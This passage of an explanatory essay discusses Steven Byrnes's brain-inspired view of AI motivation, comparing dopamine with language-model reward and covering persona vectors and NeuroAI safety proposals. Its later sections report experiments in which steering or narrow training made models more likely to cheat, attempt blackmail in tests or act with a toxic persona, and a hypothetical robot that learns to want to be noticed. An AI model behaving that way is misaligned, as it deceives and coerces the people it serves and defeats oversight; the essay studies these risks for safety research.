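$$R = f \times a \times p$$

Here $f$ runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, $a$ is Mia's arousal, and $p$ is how pleased the other person seems. If Tom is a friend ($f = 1$), her arousal is moderate ($a = 0.5$) and he seems pleased ($p = 0.8$), the reward is 0.4. If he is also her boss and $a$ rises to 1, the reward doubles to 0.8. If he is instead a rival ($f = -0.5$) and $a$ is still 1, the reward is −0.4, so his pleasure is unpleasant to her.

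Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors, but calls his examples of social drives speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has found the cells that would compute this reward. Rats will free a trapped companion only if they are friendly toward it, which fits the proposal. But Byrnes points out that rats might simply find a companion's happy squeaks rewarding.

### Evidence for built-in training signals

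Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, writes in Asterisk in support of Byrnes's approach. He argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have neglected training signals. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next token, but evolution may have given the brain many training signals, each suited to a different region or stage of development. In an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he suggests these signals could help explain how people learn so much from so little data.

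Songbirds provide some of the best evidence for Byrnes's account. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to how closely each note matches the memory. When the bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these error signals. The reward therefore depends on something the bird has learned and on its social situation, as the account requires.

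Marblestone also cites the fruit fly, which has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron serving different compartments of its learning centre. In mice, a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This variety is weaker evidence, because these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which may need specialised cells.

### Human-like ability without human-like motives

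Byrnes describes three groups of drives that engineers could give an AI. A few, such as curiosity, may be necessary for general intelligence. Others, such as compassion and a sense of fairness, are part of normal human psychology but may not be necessary. The rest, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance, have no equivalent in any animal.

Developers who want a capable system have a reason to copy the learning subsystem and add curiosity, along with whatever drive makes the system do its job. They have less reason to add compassion, and don't know how to. Byrnes therefore expects brain-like AI, by default, to have human-like abilities and "radically nonhuman" motives. The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins has argued that a copy of the cortex would be safe because it would have no more goals than a map on a table. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex alone, and that safety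 depends on what developers attach to it.

Byrnes's main evidence that intelligence doesn't require normal social drives is that some sociopaths are highly capable. They can understand ethics without caring about it. This shows that ability doesn't fully depend on compassion, but sociopaths still share most other human drives and grow up among people, so their example can't show how a mind with no human drives would develop.

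The argument doesn't depend on the chemistry itself, because an ordinary number in a machine could do the job of a burst of dopamine if the machine calculated it from the right inputs. Byrnes doesn't think engineers need to copy the brain cell by cell. His example is the crab's stomach circuit, which has extremely complicated chemistry but produces a rhythm that a programmer could generate in one line of code. He similarly guesses that although removing glia would disrupt the brain, evolution could have built equivalent circuits without them.

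Byrnes is much less confident that the hypothalamus and brainstem can be described so simply. Evolution may have shaped a single instinct to be useful in hundreds of unrelated situations, leaving no simple rule for an engineer to copy. If so, the source of human motives could be harder to reproduce than the source of human intelligence.

### Is the brain so neatly divided?

Byrnes argues that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems, and that even a fruit fly has something similar. The two-part picture resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, but he rejects that theory's claim that evolution added a rational new brain on top of a primitive old one.

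Learned and innate processes also affect each other, which is a harder problem. The songbird's error signal comes from a learned memory, and dopamine neurons in mice and rats can respond to neutral cues or to the animal's own actions. The steering subsystem also changes somewhat with experience. Byrnes can accommodate all of this because his learned predictors feed back into the steering subsystem, but these interactions make the boundary between learned and innate processes harder to test.

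Researchers also disagree about how much of the mind genes specify. Some evolutionary psychologists think genes build specialised mental modules, for example for understanding objects or other people. If that is right, copying a general learning algorithm might not be enough for human-like ability. Heyes's *Rethinking Norm Psychology* challenges the theory that people inherit specialised mechanisms for following social rules, and proposes an explanation based on cultural evolution. On that view, an AI might need the right social experience more than a copy of a human instinct for following rules.

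Byrnes's account of social rules also has a gap. A reader of *Social drives 2*, his later essay developing the idea, objected that a desire for approval can explain why people keep enforcing a rule but not why anyone started. The proposed answer is that such behaviour begins for non-social reasons and approval then sustains it. This is plausible, but it makes the desire for approval only part of the explanation.

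### How dopamine differs from a chatbot's reward

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward changes its weights. This reward differs in several ways from dopamine, which people often compare it to.

| | Dopamine | Reward for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What it depends on | Mostly rewards and expectations, but also neutral cues or actions in some regions; hunger and other needs affect it | Human preferences, often estimated by another model, or an automatic check such as a software test |
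| When it acts | Moment by moment, throughout life | Usually after a whole answer, and only during training |
| What it shapes | Recently active synapses, and how neurons respond at the time | The weights, and so only later answers |

The timing of rewards makes a large difference. Suppose a model tries a problem four times and succeeds once. Its average reward is 0.25, so a common training method gives the successful answer a score of $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. Every token in that answer gets the same score, even those in a wrong step that the model later corrected.

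A learner with moment-by-moment predictions could assign credit better. Suppose it estimates its chance of success as 0.25 at the start, 0.1 after the mistake and 0.6 after the correction. Its prediction errors are −0.15 for the mistake, +0.5 for the correction and +0.4 for the final success. These also add up to 0.75, but they penalise the mistake and give the correction the most credit.

Marblestone told Patel that it is "kind of crazy" that language models learn so well without such value estimates. Some training methods do include them, however, and even without them, subtracting the average reward turns the score into a crude prediction error. The score therefore has a limited resemblance to dopamine, which is strongest in how the signal is calculated and weakest in what produces it.

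### From human values to AI values

People come to value things that no innate circuit can detect, such as justice for strangers or the state of the world after their own death. A learner can therefore end up wanting things that go well beyond the events that trained it. By the same reasoning, rewarding an AI for helpful answers guarantees neither that it will want to help nor that it will want reward for its own sake.

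An AI rewarded for good behaviour will not necessarily develop a conscience as a child does. Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* that a robot rewarded whenever its owner notices it following rules would learn to want to be noticed. He thinks people's desire for approval also responds to their private thoughts, because the brain's reward system has access to them. That would explain why people take pride in being honest when nobody is watching.

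Language models complicate this argument because they learn from human writing before they receive any reward. They can pick up helpfulness, modesty and other human habits by imitation, without the drives that produce these habits in people. Byrnes accepts that they behave this way, but says he can't judge whether the behaviour will last as they become more powerful, and he doesn't expect language models to lead to general intelligence anyway. Whether it will last is the more urgent question, because the leading AI systems are still language models.

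Safe motives may not have to be human ones, either. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* acknowledges that an AI with alien motives will be harder for people to predict in new situations. But if today's models have strange motives and still behave well in many unfamiliar situations, that is some reason for hope, though it can't show how the same motives would work in a much more powerful system.

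### Moods and personas in language models

Neuromodulators can put much of a brain into a different state, such as alertness or fear. Language models have no diffusing chemicals, but researchers have found internal patterns that also affect many kinds of behaviour at once.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere described persona vectors. They prompted a model to show a trait, such as flattery or malice, then prompted it to avoid the trait. They subtracted the model's average internal activity in the second case from its average in the first, which gave a list of numbers, $v$, for the trait. When they added a multiple of $v$ to the model's activity as it wrote, it showed more of the trait.

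The artificial unit from the first section shows why this resembles neuromodulation. If a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ receives activity $h$, adding $\alpha v$ changes its input to:

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) + b = w \cdot h + (b + \alpha\, w \cdot v)$$

Adding a pattern to the network's activity has the same effect as changing the bias of every unit that reads it, each by a different amount, if we ignore the rescaling steps in a real transformer. Modulators can have a similar effect in the crab's stomach circuit.

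These patterns can influence learning too. When the researchers added the vector for an unwanted trait during further training, the model acquired less of that trait, apparently because its weights no longer had to change to produce it. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that training a model on bad advice in a narrow area could make it behave badly in general. They traced much of the change to a pattern associated with a toxic persona.

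The similarity is weaker in how long the states last. In 2026, Anthropic researchers found patterns for many emotions in one of the company's Claude models. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to cheat or attempt blackmail in tests, while strengthening the one for calm made both less likely. But the patterns mostly followed the emotion relevant to the text at that point, which could be that of a character in a story. A surge of noradrenaline can outlast the event that caused it, whereas a language model has to keep reconstructing its state from the text.

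A few measurable patterns can affect a wide range of a model's behaviour, which is useful for alignment because developers can monitor them for signs of trouble, whether or not they resemble chemical signalling. The experiments don't show that a model feels desperate, just as detecting a fear signal in an astrocyte doesn't show that the cell is afraid.

### Which safety proposals need the chemistry?

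*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reviews eight ways neuroscience could make AI safer. Most would work without a detailed account of neuromodulators or glia.

| Proposal | Need for chemistry or glia |
|---|---|
| Copy what makes human senses robust | Low; the main data are neurons' responses to sights and sounds |
| Simulate brains and bodies from recordings | Indirect; chemical states affect the recordings |
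| Build biophysically detailed brain models | High |
| Build AI on models of human thinking | Low; the main data are people's choices in tasks |
| Train AI further on brain data | Low |
| Recreate the challenges of evolution in training | Low |
| Work out the brain's training signals | Moderate; measuring neuromodulators could help, but behaviour also gives clues |
| Use neuroscience methods to interpret AI | None |

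The proposal to work out the brain's training signals most resembles those of Byrnes and Marblestone. Researchers could, for example, use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what an animal finds rewarding from its choices. Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. Measuring neuromodulators and neuropeptides could help explain such differences, but AI developers need a rule for when to give reward.

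Detailed brain models rely on chemistry the most, and Mineault and colleagues expect these models to take many years and a lot of computing. But the researchers are less willing than Byrnes to set the details aside, because nobody can yet predict which properties of the brain make people behave safely. They recommend working at several levels of detail at once.

Even a faithful copy might not be safe, since people wage war, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation. Mineault and colleagues therefore want to copy selected strengths, such as cooperation and understanding other minds. Such selection may be difficult, because in Byrnes's proposed circuit the same few cells produce compassion for friends and spite toward enemies. An engineer would have to keep $f$ from going negative without losing the circuit's other functions.

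*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a later roadmap, gives neuromodulators more prominence. It recommends learning at several timescales under neuromodulatory control, mainly to make AI less brittle. That could make a system more reliable in unfamiliar conditions, which is part of safety. But a system that adapts better will also be better at pursuing a harmful goal, unless the signals controlling its learning discourage it from doing so.
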